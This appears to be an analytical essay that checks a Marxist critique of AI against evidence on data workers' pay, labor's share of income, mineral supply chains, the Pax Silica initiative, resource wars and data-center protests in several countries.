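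Data workers do many jobs. Some draw boxes around the pedestrians in a photograph so that a car's software can learn to recognize them. Others mark the better of two chatbot answers, and engineers use thousands of these choices to adjust the model. Testers try to get a model to give dangerous or offensive answers. Moderators remove violent or abusive material, and some workers perform tasks that customers believe a machine is doing.

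Companies often divide this work in the way Braverman described. Firms such as Mindrift break large projects into small tasks whose combined results form a training dataset, according to the Pulitzer Center. Workers may not know who the customer is or what the finished system will do. Some AI developers seek out people with specialist knowledge, but one biologist told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that people with and without doctorates were now doing the same work.

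AI developers rarely employ these people directly. They hire vendors such as Scale AI, whose clients include OpenAI, Microsoft and the US Defense Department, according to AFP (2025). The vendors may use subcontractors. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that supplies workers to Google, uses at least seven staffing firms. Two people who do the same task for the same client can therefore have different employers, pay and sick leave. The arrangement also lets the client set a budget and deadlines without taking on an employer's legal duties.

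Nobody knows how many data workers there are. AWU-CWA and TechEquity estimate that the makers of the largest models rely on tens of thousands. The journalist Josh Dzieza told Connecticut Public (2023) that he had heard estimates in the millions for annotation work of all kinds. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* gives a range of 154 million to 435 million, but that covers all online gig workers, most of whom don't work on AI.

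### Pay in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States

Most data workers live in low-wage countries. AFP, citing research by the sociologist Antonio Casilli, reports that they are typically 18 to 30 years old and badly paid for their level of education.

Kenya became the best-known example after TIME reported that OpenAI had used workers there, paid less than $2 an hour, to make ChatGPT less toxic. Insecure work can be as serious a problem as low pay. Dzieza described Victor, a student in Nairobi who labeled images for self-driving cars. His pay fell over time, and he had weeks of plentiful work followed by weeks with none.

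People in the Philippines who worked for Scale AI told The Washington Post in 2023 that the company routinely delayed or canceled their payments. Columbia Journalism Review quotes one of them, Paul, who knew that the budget was large and complained that none of it was "trickling down to us".

American data workers earn much more in dollars, but many still struggle. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, the median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and only 23 percent had health insurance from their employer.

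The hourly wage overstates what many data workers earn for their time. Twenty-six percent spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent of respondents were paid for this time. A worker who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours unpaid makes $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. Unpaid training lowers the rate further. AlgorithmWatch, which interviewed more than 50 data workers around the world, found that Outlier, a platform for AI training work, mostly did not pay workers for the time they spent being trained.

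Software often controls the pace. A worker for the vendor Telus said he might get five minutes to check a three-hour YouTube video, with no pay for any extra time. Others had two hours to make a chatbot break its rules and earned nothing if they failed. One woman who checked facts all day under a strict time limit called herself "a factory worker for knowledge". Nearly a third of respondents had been suspended, and 88 percent of them were not paid during the suspension.

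Many respondents wanted to keep their jobs if the pay and conditions improved. They liked choosing their hours and working from home. Thirty-four percent reported a disability, and some could not easily have worked elsewhere, which makes the flexibility valuable but also leaves them less able to refuse bad terms.

### The source of the homelessness claim

Robinson claims that low pay left some ChatGPT workers homeless. This probably comes from *I Tracked Down the Hidden Workers Secretly Powering ChatGPT*, a film by the news organization More Perfect Union. MIT's *Video featuring Daron Acemoglu* (2026) announced the film on 8 May, about six weeks before Robinson's essay. The reporter Karen Hao interviewed data workers for the film, which cites a statistic that 22 percent of them had experienced homelessness.

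That statistic comes from a survey of 160 data workers in the United States that AWU-CWA and TechEquity conducted between April and July 2025. They also interviewed 15 of the workers at length. Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025) announced the results that September.

Robinson claims more than the survey supports. Respondents said they had been homeless because they couldn't afford to move or couldn't find housing within their means. The published result gives no dates, so some of them may have been homeless years before they started data work, and the result can't establish that data work was the cause. It also can't establish what share of ChatGPT's workers were homeless, because the largest groups of respondents worked for Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and many of those quoted worked on Google products.

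The sample is also small and unlikely to be representative. Only 160 people responded, so 22 percent is about 35 people. The researchers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks after testing the questions on union members, so people with grievances may have been more likely to respond. The survey is still good evidence that some Americans who train AI face serious hardship, and the detailed accounts of unpaid waiting and impossible deadlines do not depend on the sample being typical.

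### Lawsuits, unions and the threat of losing the contract

Data workers have won some improvements. Google's search raters got their first raise in 2023, from as little as $10 an hour to $14, with a promise of $15 by the end of that year. In 2024, people who worked on Google Help for Accenture negotiated a union contract that guarantees remote work, 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks of severance pay. It also bans software that monitors their keystrokes and mouse movements. Raters at GlobalLogic are campaigning for standardized pay and say the company has retaliated against them.

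In Kenya, workers who moderated Facebook content voted to unionize and sued the company. Workers from several African countries are now suing Facebook's owner, Meta, and its former moderation contractor, Sama, for more than $1.6 billion, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *AI and the exploitation of Kenyan workers* (2026).

The same article reports a setback for workers at Sama, a contractor that had stopped moderating content for Meta but still labeled data for it. In April 2026 Sama gave notice of 1,108 layoffs at its Nairobi office and said that Meta was ending a major contract there. Because Meta hires through a contractor, a union that bargains with Sama cannot make Meta renew the contract, whatever Meta's reasons for ending it. Kirn Gill II, a search rater for Telus in Missouri, also expected to lose his $14-an-hour job when the state's minimum wage rose to $15.

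These disputes are class struggle in the ordinary Marxist sense, because the workers confront the people who pay them or control their work. Some workers also worry about what they are producing. In the American survey, 52 percent of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent thought it would replace their own.

### Whether higher output raises wages

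Machines have been replacing human labor for more than two centuries, and wages in industrial countries are now many times higher than when this began. Economists therefore object to the idea that labor-saving technology must make workers poorer. If a kneading machine lets each baker make more bread, a bakery owner can cut her prices, sell more and perhaps keep all her bakers. Each baker also brings in more money, which gives rival bakeries a reason to offer higher pay.

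Marxists reply that workers receive the gain only if they can demand it. Average hourly pay equals output per hour multiplied by labor's share, the part of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits:

*w* = *λ* × *y*

Suppose workers produce $50 of output an hour and labor's share is 60 percent, so they earn $30. AI then raises output by a fifth, to $60. If labor's share stays the same, pay rises to $36. If the share falls to 50 percent, pay stays at $30 and owners keep the entire gain. If the share falls below 50 percent, pay drops below $30 even though workers produce more.

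Labor's share of output in the US nonfarm business sector fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*. The share was 63.9 percent in early 2000, and at that level the same output would provide about 21 percent more pay. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a Commerce Department measure that covers the whole economy, in which employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. If that continues, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half.

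The fall in labor's share of national income is some of the best evidence for Robinson's view that owners have gained at workers' expense, but AI can't explain most of it. Labor's share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026), so the steepest part of the fall came before generative AI. Economists disagree about how much to blame on automation, weaker bargaining power and changes in how businesses record their income (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026).

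Recent pay figures also fit the Marxist reply better than the optimistic account. Quartz (2026) reported that productivity in the first quarter of 2026 was 2.8 percent higher than a year earlier. But hourly pay and benefits, adjusted for consumer prices, fell by 0.1 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Inflation was part of the reason, since pay rose in dollars. One year is too short to settle the question, and past technologies sometimes took decades to raise wages.

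AI can weaken workers' bargaining power before it replaces many of them. An employee who sees few job openings is less likely to quit or press for a raise, and her employer knows it. The hiring slump could therefore hold down pay for millions of people who are never laid off. Barr said the distribution of AI's gains would depend partly on workers' bargaining power and partly on competition among AI companies, according to IANS's *US* (2026). Cheap, widely available AI could help small businesses expand and hire, but if a few developers dominate, their owners could keep much of the return.

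Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants the government to keep the job market tight. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, so that workers could turn down bad offers. If that worked, workers could share in the gains even though the same companies still owned AI. Robinson's argument emphasizes ownership more, but his claim that AI is harmful "in the hands of" a particular class is compatible with workers limiting what that class can do with it.

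## Minerals, land and energy taken from other countries

AI companies also depend on mines, refineries and factories in dozens of countries. Robinson writes that the transnational capitalist class "seizes land, energy, and mineral resources" to supply data centers, and he calls this an extreme form of extractivism. He then presents this expansion as the main cause of several wars.

### Extractivism, trade and dispossession

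The Uruguayan ecologist Eduardo Gudynas wrote one of the best-known definitions of extractivism: large-scale extraction in which at least half of the output is exported with little or no processing.

A country can also export raw materials and keep much of the gain, as Norway has with oil. Suppose a foreign company digs up ore worth $100 million a year. It pays $15 million in local wages, $10 million to local suppliers and $15 million in tax, so the host country receives $40 million. If pollution and lost farmland cost residents $20 million, the country gains $20 million overall. If the tax were only $5 million and the damage $40 million, it would lose $10 million. Even in the first case, the farmers who lose their land may get none of the wages or tax revenue.

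In *The New Imperialism* (2003), the geographer David Harvey used the term "accumulation by dispossession" to describe how owners acquire things in the first place. A bakery owner normally profits from her bakers' work. She would profit by dispossession if the council evicted the family next door and gave her the house, or sold her a public mill for a tenth of its value. Harvey was updating Marx's account of how English landowners fenced off common land.

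A mine can be extractivist without dispossessing anyone, if the company pays a fair price for the land and ships the ore abroad. Robinson's word "seizes" implies dispossession, but companies buy most of the minerals in a server through ordinary sales. Some communities do lose land against their will. In *Engines of progress or machines of exploitation?*, Michael Clements (2026) of the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre describes Indigenous peoples who face dispossession by mines that feed AI supply chains. He calls what these mines produce "transition minerals" because electric cars and wind turbines also use them.

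Robinson's most extreme example of dispossession involves land. In The Philosophical Salon, he writes that Donald Trump's "Board of Peace" has a plan to build AI-powered cities in Gaza while Palestinians leave, supposedly by choice, for another country. If carried out, the plan would exactly fit Harvey's term "accumulation by dispossession."

### From the mine to the data center

A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing, contains at least 20 minerals, according to the energy news site Latitude Media.

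The copper in a server's cables may start in Chile, the largest producer, in rock that is less than 1 percent copper. Miners blast and crush the rock, and a plant separates out the copper-bearing minerals. A smelter, quite possibly in China, then purifies the metal, and a factory draws it into wire.

The chip starts as quartz. Furnaces turn the quartz into silicon, which other plants purify and slice into thin wafers. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, where factories build up circuits on each wafer in hundreds of steps. These factories need helium, and Qatar exports more of it than any other country.

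Data center equipment also contains small quantities of several other metals. Gallium goes into advanced chips and power equipment. Tantalum, much of it from Congo and Rwanda, goes into capacitors, the small parts that steady the flow of electricity. Hard drives and fans use strong magnets made with rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and some backup batteries contain cobalt from Congo. Workers in Asia and Mexico assemble most of the servers.

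Pay and conditions differ along this chain. At Escondida in Chile, the world's largest copper mine, a union went on strike in August 2024 and within days won bonuses of about $32,000 per worker. In eastern Congo, thousands of people dig for coltan, the ore of tantalum, with hand tools for a few dollars a day. Most Congolese cobalt comes from large industrial mines in the south, many of them Chinese-owned, but people there, including children, also dig cobalt by hand.

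Mining regions receive very little of what AI companies spend. Suppose a rack of AI servers costs $3 million and contains 200 kilograms of copper. At $12 a kilogram, the copper is worth $2,400, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the price. The companies that design and make the chips and build the servers receive far more.

That supports Robinson's complaint about who gains, but it makes his account of war less plausible. A buyer could pay double for the copper and hardly notice, so AI companies have little reason to want a war for cheaper metal. A shortage is a much bigger threat to them, because a factory that runs out of one ingredient may be unable to finish its chips.

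A shortage could most easily start in refining. In 2025 the top refining country for each of the main energy minerals refined an average of 70 percent of the supply, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). Indonesia leads in nickel and China in most of the others. China also mines many of its own minerals. Byrappa, Buzna and Kovats (2026), in a study for a Hungarian research institute, report that China accounted for 69.2 percent of recorded rare earth mining in 2024, with the United States second at 11.5 percent. The two countries with the largest AI industries therefore mined about four-fifths of the recorded total themselves.

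Countries other than China are likely to remain suppliers of raw material for some time. The IEA expects announced rare earth mines outside China to have a capacity of nearly 50,000 tonnes by 2035. Planned refineries could handle fewer than 40,000 tonnes, and factories for metals, alloys and magnets only about 18,000. This gap is good evidence of extractivism in Gudynas's sense. But China currently does most of the processing, so the benefits go largely to a country outside the Western alliance Robinson describes.

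### Data centers' share of demand

Data centers account for a small share of demand for most minerals. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, an article on an investment site, cites IEA estimates that data centers in 2030 will need the equivalent of 2 percent of 2024 world demand for copper and silicon, 3 percent for rare earths and 11 percent for gallium.

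Cobalt is not among the four. Electric cars use roughly two-fifths of it, and much of the rest goes into phones, laptops, aircraft engines and industrial alloys. Many data centers use backup batteries that contain no cobalt.

Other uses consume much more copper than data centers do. China's expanding electricity grid was the biggest source of growth in copper demand over two recent years, according to Breakthrough Energy's *Global copper supplies won't keep up with demand*. The IEA expects annual copper demand to rise by about 7 million tonnes by 2040. Data centers would use 512,000 tonnes in total in 2030, equal to about 7 percent of that increase.

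Electric cars, which critics often blame for new mines, accounted for around 320 million of the roughly 8 billion tonnes of critical mineral ore mined in 2024, or 4 percent, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). Their share is far larger for particular minerals, such as lithium and cobalt. The energy sector as a whole, including cars, batteries, grids and solar panels, produced about 75 percent of the growth in demand for the main energy minerals in 2025.

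The estimates cover all data centers, so AI's share is smaller. But they probably leave out most of the copper in the power lines and plants that supply the buildings. Data centers should use about 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2030, so counting a proportional share of that copper would add little to the total. Their share of new lines and plants would be larger, because their demand is growing faster than other users'.

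Investment in critical minerals fell by 9 percent in 2025, the first substantial drop since 2020, while electricity use by AI data centers rose by half. Mining companies should have been spending more if AI had set off a worldwide rush for minerals. Lithium specialists cut their spending by around 40 percent after several years of strong growth. Copper companies raised theirs by 8 percent, but the IEA attributes their confidence to copper's role in electricity systems generally.

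Gallium is the exception, because refiners recover it mainly as a by-product of aluminum and zinc, and there are hardly any gallium mines for an army to seize. Data centers could need more than a tenth of the current supply by 2030. Invezz's *Data centres on track to outpace Japan’s electricity usage by 2030* (2025) puts China's share of refining at about 99 percent, and Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* puts it at 95 percent. A government that wants more gallium needs refineries or a better relationship with China.

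### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the US State Department launched the Pax Silica initiative to make AI supply chains less dependent on China. The name recalls the Pax Romana, the long peace that Rome imposed on its empire.

Seven countries signed the founding declaration at the launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington technology think tank, counts 25 signatories by August 2026, including India, Germany, Chile, Kazakhstan and the European Union. By then, 35 countries had signed a separate statement on access to AI. Paraguay became the 26th signatory of the main declaration in October, according to IANS's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026).

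The declaration isn't binding. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the text, in which the signatories agree to encourage joint projects along the whole chain, from refining minerals to building AI models. They also promise to coordinate how they protect sensitive technologies, cooperate on screening investments, and respond to dumping and "state-backed overcapacity". The Korea Times (2025) noted that the declaration doesn't name China, although these complaints are clearly about China.

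Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. It sets out a common way to identify the technologies and infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, including ports, power networks and data systems, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The signatories also proposed five working groups, two of which would deal with supply chains and security hubs.

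Robinson treats the language of Pax Silica almost as an admission. He quotes Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed it, as saying that this century "runs on compute and the minerals that feed it". The quotation is accurate and shows that US officials regard minerals as a strategic need of the AI industry. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that officials from at least two dozen countries met AI companies and prominent investors at a summit in June. The meeting fits Robinson's picture of governments and capital working together.

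But Robinson changes the meaning of his other main quotation by turning a forecast into a plan. He writes that Pax Silica involves developing supply chains that "are to drive" historic demand for energy, minerals and new markets. The declaration's signatories say they believe that growth in AI will produce this demand.

Helberg gave a different reason for the initiative when India joined, saying that the signatories were rejecting "weaponized dependency" and blackmail, according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. This is another rivalry between states that Robinson's theory has trouble explaining, although the American side is divided. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* reports that some on the "tech right" see China mainly as a business opportunity, as Robinson would expect, while others see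 it as the United States' greatest adversary.

Pax Silica has mostly expanded among countries at peace. Robinson names Venezuela, Iran, Congo and Sudan as places where the hunt for resources has led to war or upheaval, but none of them has signed the declaration.

### The wars Robinson attributes to the expansion

Robinson calls the demand for AI's resources "the big picture" behind upheavals from Venezuela to Greenland. In his longer version in The Philosophical Salon, he adds Ukraine and Myanmar and attributes all of these upheavals to "a common, systemic catalyst", by which he means the expansion of the AI capital bloc. In *The Dark Side of the Data Center Boom*, a May 2026 article in the left-wing CounterPunch, Melissa Garriga also blames data centers for wars over fuel and minerals.

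Eastern Congo is Robinson's strongest case. In 2024 the M23, a Rwandan-backed rebel group, captured the mining area of Rubaya, which produces about 15 percent of the world's tantalum. United Nations investigators estimated that the rebels were collecting around $800,000 a month from the coltan trade there. But the fighting has older causes. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, some of those responsible fled into Congo, and Rwanda invaded twice in the following years. Historians of the region also point to disputes over land and citizenship, and to a Congolese army that cannot control the area. Congo's cobalt, the mineral that campaigners mention most often, comes from the south, hundreds of kilometers from the M23's territory.

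The important mineral in Sudan is gold, which the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces both sell to pay for weapons. The war between them began in April 2023 after they disagreed over merging their troops. Electronics of all kinds use less than a tenth of the world's gold, and far more goes into jewelry and investment. Much of Sudan's gold goes to the United Arab Emirates, a large investor in AI. UN experts and others have accused the UAE of arming the Rapid Support Forces, which the UAE denies. Even if the accusation is true, it connects an AI investor to the war without making AI the reason for the war.

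Venezuela has the world's largest proven oil reserves, and Trump said openly that he wanted American oil companies to return after US forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. That is good evidence of a resource motive, but oil generates less than 1 percent of US electricity. Garriga avoids this problem by counting all fossil fuels together. She says they provide almost 60 percent of data centers' power, but nearly all of that is gas and coal. She also claims that data centers' emergency generators run constantly, but they normally do not. US officials gave drug trafficking as their reason for removing Maduro, and analysts also name migration and his alliances with Cuba, Russia and China.

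Iran has enormous reserves of oil and gas. The United States and Israel said they went to war over its nuclear and missile programs, after decades of hostility that began with the revolution of 1979. The war also damaged the AI industry's supplies, which is a reason to doubt that a bloc went to war there to secure materials for AI. According to the IEA, the conflict disrupted Qatar's helium production, which affected chip manufacturing. It also raised the price of sulfuric acid, which refiners use to extract copper, nickel and cobalt.

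Trump has repeatedly demanded Greenland from Denmark. The island has large rare earth deposits but no mine producing them. Mike Waltz, Trump's incoming national security adviser, said in January 2025 that the interest in Greenland was about critical minerals and natural resources. Trump said in December 2025 that it was about national security, not minerals. He first proposed buying the island in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, and specialists in Arctic defense emphasize its position on the shortest missile routes between Russia and the United States. Minerals are probably one motive, but if data centers use only 3 percent of rare earths, demand for magnets in cars, wind turbines and weapons explains more of the interest than AI does.

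Myanmar, which Robinson mentions without discussing its minerals, would have been a better example than Sudan. Rebels there captured an important rare earth mining area near the Chinese border in 2024. But the civil war grew out of the 2021 military coup, and most of the demand for those rare earths comes from electric motors and turbines.

Most of these conflicts also began, or have roots, before the AI boom. Robinson can reply that the surplus capital behind the boom is much older. That reply keeps his broader theory intact but makes AI less important to it, because a search for profit that began in the 1970s can explain wars over oil or gold whether or not anyone builds a data center. It also makes the theory very hard to test, because almost every country has something investors might want, so Robinson could fit almost any war into the theory. Conflict mostly doesn't follow the minerals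 that data centers need most, which is a better test of his account. The largest supplier of copper is Chile, and the largest supplier of gallium is China.

### How AI demand could make violence worse

AI companies almost certainly use some minerals from conflict zones. Tantalum from different mines gets mixed during smuggling and refining, so buyers often can't tell whether what they bought came from rebel territory.

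AI demand could also make the violence worse by raising mineral prices. In *This Mine Is Mine!* (2017), Nicolas Berman and colleagues compared parts of Africa with and without mines as world prices changed between 1997 and 2010. They estimated that rising prices might explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence across the continent. When prices rise, armed groups that control a mine earn more and can pay more fighters, and their rivals have more reason to attack.

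The size of AI's contribution depends on how much it raises the price. Suppose data centers add 3 percent to world demand for tantalum. If a 1 percent higher price brings 0.2 percent more ore to market and makes other buyers cut their purchases by 0.3 percent, the price must rise until the market balances:

3 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 6 percent

At that price, miners also sell 1.2 percent more ore. An armed group that took a fixed share of the ore's value would earn about 7 percent more, for example $858,000 a month instead of $800,000. The effect would be larger if new mines were slow to open, and close to zero if the group lost control of the mine. No one has measured AI's effect on violence in Congo, but a small increase is plausible.

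The evidence does not support the further claim that AI demand causes these wars. Without AI, the M23 would still have had a source of income and a foreign sponsor, and Sudan's generals would still have had reason to fight for control of the army.

### Dividing the world by country or by class

Many critics describe the same supply chain as colonialism. *Oligarchical AI Neocolonialism*, a 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that countries whose servers, algorithms and patents belong to foreign owners will become "permanent digital tenants" who pay rent on their own minerals, water and data. It compares this to the 19th-century cotton trade, in which Lancashire's mills turned raw cotton from abroad into cloth and kept most of the profit.

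The colonial account divides the world into countries that take and countries that lose, while Robinson divides it into owners and everyone else. The two imply different remedies. If the Congolese state bought the country's cobalt mines, a critic of colonialism could count that as a victory, but Robinson would ask whether the diggers' pay had changed. The colonial account better explains why a government with little bargaining power accepts bad terms. Robinson gives an example of this pressure when he writes that the United States has used tariff negotiations to demand that other countries repeal laws regulating AI. His account better explains why a minister in Kinshasa may gain from a mine that ruins a Congolese farmer, or why a household in Memphis breathes the exhaust from an American company's turbines.

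The Philippines, which joined Pax Silica in April 2026, has elements of both. The government plans a 4,000-acre industrial zone on the island of Luzon, and the US State Department praised the country's "young and technically skilled workforce", according to The Star's *The Philippines joins led US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). Farmers' groups fear losing land. A coalition of scientists and environmentalists expects the country to supply nickel and copper while the valuable manufacturing stays abroad. In May the head of the Philippine agency developing the site said the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for diplomatic immunity for its staff, and that his government had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity.

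Officials in such countries answer that they already export raw materials, and that refineries and data centers would earn them more. The Philippine government also says that foreign companies, not taxpayers, will pay for the damage their factories cause. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank generally sympathetic to American alliances, argues that the US offer, Pax Silica, needs incentives for processing minerals in the countries that mine them.

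Some governments have restricted mineral exports, which doesn't fit a story in which poor countries simply have their resources taken from them. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, so companies that wanted its nickel had to refine it there. It now refines more nickel than any other country, and its nickel exports are worth far more than before. But Chinese companies own most of the refining capacity, and an explosion at one Chinese-owned smelter in 2023 killed 21 workers. Congo has set quotas on its cobalt exports. The IEA expects these quotas to help widen the gap between supply and demand to more than 25 percent by 2035.

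Paraguay wants to sell its abundant hydropower to AI companies. When it joined Pax Silica, the two governments named no projects, companies or investments, so Paraguay has yet to negotiate terms. A 100-megawatt data center running all year would use 876 million kilowatt-hours, so charging 5 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 3 would bring the country an additional $17.5 million a year. A hundred permanent jobs paying $15,000 a year would bring in $1.5 million, so the electricity price would matter far more to the country than the jobs. Whether ordinary Paraguayans benefited from the extra revenue would depend on how their government used it.

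## Protests outside the United States and the claim of one global movement

Governments that compete for data centers often face opposition at home. Robinson cites examples from Ireland, Mexico, Chile, Malaysia and the Netherlands, and adds protests in Britain, Brazil, Spain and Australia "as a global movement comes into being". Some of these campaigns have achieved a lot, though not always in the way he describes. They have only begun to work together across borders.

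### Ireland

Robinson is right that data centers use over 20 percent of Ireland's electricity, more than all its urban homes combined use. Ireland's Central Statistics Office puts the data centers' share of metered consumption in 2025 at 23 percent, urban homes' at 18 percent, and all homes' at 28 percent. Between 2015 and 2025, data centers' annual use grew by 6,423 gigawatt-hours, about three-quarters of the total increase, while all other customers' use grew by 1,964.

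This may be the highest share in the world. FactCheckNI's *Energy on this island* cites a ranking that puts Ireland first, ahead of Singapore and Lithuania. Ireland is a small country where Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft run cloud computing for customers across Europe. But AI can't explain most of the growth, because data centers' share had already risen from 5 percent in 2015 to 18 percent in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

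Robinson also writes that data centers could add "nearly $740" to a household's bills over the next decade, which is about $6 a month. The figure comes from a study that Friends of the Earth Ireland and another campaign group, Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026), commissioned from the researcher Seán Fearon. It is the highest of Fearon's three estimates. According to the Irish Examiner's *Report warns of higher energy costs in the next decade*, these are €644 per household if demand from data centers is high, €461 in the middle case and €295 if it is low. The middle estimate is less than $4.50 a month.

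Fearon argues that data centers make Ireland burn more gas, which raises the wholesale price of electricity for everyone. That is plausible, but Northern Ireland's energy regulator, which oversees part of the same market, told FactCheckNI that it was hard to isolate the effect of any one factor on prices. Even a small monthly sum matters to some people. Fearon found that the poorest households paid an extra €209 in total between 2021 and 2023, when energy was already very expensive.

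Irish opponents of data centers had an early success in 2018, when Apple abandoned a $1 billion project in Athenry after objectors took their case to the Supreme Court. The government then used legislation to have large applications bypass local councils, according to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). In autumn 2025, Friends of the Earth protested outside parliament under the slogan "Energy for Who?", with support from the Irish Congress of Trade Unions (Conlon, *Dáil protest over data centres as families face soaring bills*, 2025).

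More than 250 people came to a meeting in Naas, a town of about 26,000 near Dublin, to discuss two planned data centers. One, Herbata, could draw up to 180 megawatts. The campaigners want a review of the town's zoning, more openness, protection for local resources and a national moratorium, according to the Kildare Nationalist's *Campaigners demand review of Naas data centre land zoning*. They also suggested that data centers could add about €715 to each household's electricity bill, apparently misreading Fearon's estimate of a total of €715 million for all Irish households from 2015 to 2023, or about €360 each.

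Robinson calls the Irish opposition a "growing mass movement". It has broad support, but the most important limit on Irish data centers came from the grid operator, which stopped issuing new connections around Dublin in 2021 because it feared blackouts. That pause ended in December 2025, when the energy regulator published rules that let new data centers run on fossil fuels for six years, after which at least 80 percent of their supply must be renewable. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026) notes that the 80 percent excludes backup generation, which often burns gas.

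Friends of the Earth Ireland and two other environmental groups are challenging those rules in the High Court, which began hearing the case in November. The regulator's lawyers denied that it had broken climate law and argued that its main role is to protect the electricity supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026).

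Opponents of individual projects have had mixed results. In September, a data center in County Mayo that the novelist Sally Rooney had opposed lost its planning permission over climate concerns. A month later, the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal from objectors to another in Ennis, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court rejects application to appeal plan for data centre in Ennis* (2026).

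### Chile and Mexico

Robinson writes that activists "shut down Google's expansion plans" in Chile in 2024. Google wanted to build a data center in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, and cool it with water from the city's overstretched aquifer. The local water rights group Mosacat campaigned against it. Its founder, Tania Rodríguez, said, "We don't need more data centers here taking our water".

An environmental court reversed the permits, ruling that the project's assessment had not properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. Google then halted its plans, according to openDemocracy's *South America’s sovereignty is being lost in Big Tech’s clouds*, and later said it would start again with air cooling. Robinson leaves out the court and makes Google's defeat sound more final than it was. The opponents still deserve much of the credit, because a court can rule only on a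 case that someone brings. Waging Nonviolence reports that residents of nearby Quilicura halted a second Google project the same year.

Technology companies have lobbied governments aggressively as data centers spread to parts of the Global South that the industry used to neglect, according to Global Voices' *The human cost of the data center push in Latin America* (2026). Chile's government wanted the investment, but in 2025 it published a national plan that steers data centers toward areas where they should do less damage. The architect Marina Otero Verzier, who helped draft the plan, told Harvard Design Magazine that the government then removed one of the opponents' best sources of information.

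Chilean data centers used to file environmental reports only because they stored diesel for their backup generators. Residents and journalists used those reports to find out how much water and electricity the buildings would need. The government has since raised the diesel threshold for these reports, and data centers now fall below it. This could make it harder for residents to bring the kind of case that stopped Google in Cerrillos.

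Robinson reports that people near a Microsoft data center in Mexico have had more frequent power cuts since it opened in 2024, and water outages that can last for weeks. He includes this under the heading "Communities Fight Back", but he describes only complaints and mentions no protest or demands. Microsoft has denied that its data centers caused the shortages.

The timing alone can't settle the dispute, because Querétaro, the central state where Microsoft built, also had a severe drought around then. Records of how much water each user pumped would be better evidence. Residents of Colón, one of the two municipalities with most of the state's data centers, often blame their dry taps on the lack of rain. Fewer know that they share their water with a new industry, according to Agência Pública's *Data centers hide behind NDAs and secrets to settle in Latin America* (2025). The state's development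 department listed 19 data center permits, so any protest there would start well after construction began.

### Malaysia and the Netherlands

Robinson describes a demonstration in the Malaysian state of Johor as the country's first data center protest. The residents wanted compensation for dust and noise, but Robinson does not report whether they received any. A developer could pay them and continue building, and much of the dust should stop when construction ends. Their complaint is reasonable, but it is much narrower than opposition to "billionaire tech oligarchs", whom Robinson names as the global movement's target.

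Robinson's Dutch example is a June 2026 protest that blocked access to the construction site of a planned Microsoft data center. He doesn't say what these protesters demanded or what the protest achieved, either. An earlier Dutch campaign would have supported his argument much better.

In February 2021 Meta proposed a 200-megawatt data center on 410 acres of farmland outside Zeewolde, a town of just over 22,000 people. Officials had negotiated with the company for two years without revealing its name. Residents and farmers objected to the secrecy and to a foreign corporation using scarce renewable energy. They organized a petition, and 20 activists from the climate group Extinction Rebellion occupied the public hall of the council building.

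The council approved the project anyway in December 2021. The national government then paused new hyperscale projects, a party that opposed the data center took control of the council, and the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed. Meta gave up in July 2022. The Netherlands now restricts data centers over 70 megawatts to two designated sites. This limit is more durable than Ireland's grid pause because elected politicians adopted it under public pressure, and a later government would have to reverse it openly. Companies can still build data centers under the limit, as Microsoft's plans show.

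### What would make the protests one movement

Protests can have similar causes without belonging to one movement, since the protesters may never have heard of one another. The sociologist Mario Diani defined a social movement as a network of informal ties among people and groups who take part in the same conflict and share an identity. The school climate strikes of September 2019 fit that definition well, because students in more than 150 countries walked out of classes in the same week, used the same name and made similar demands.

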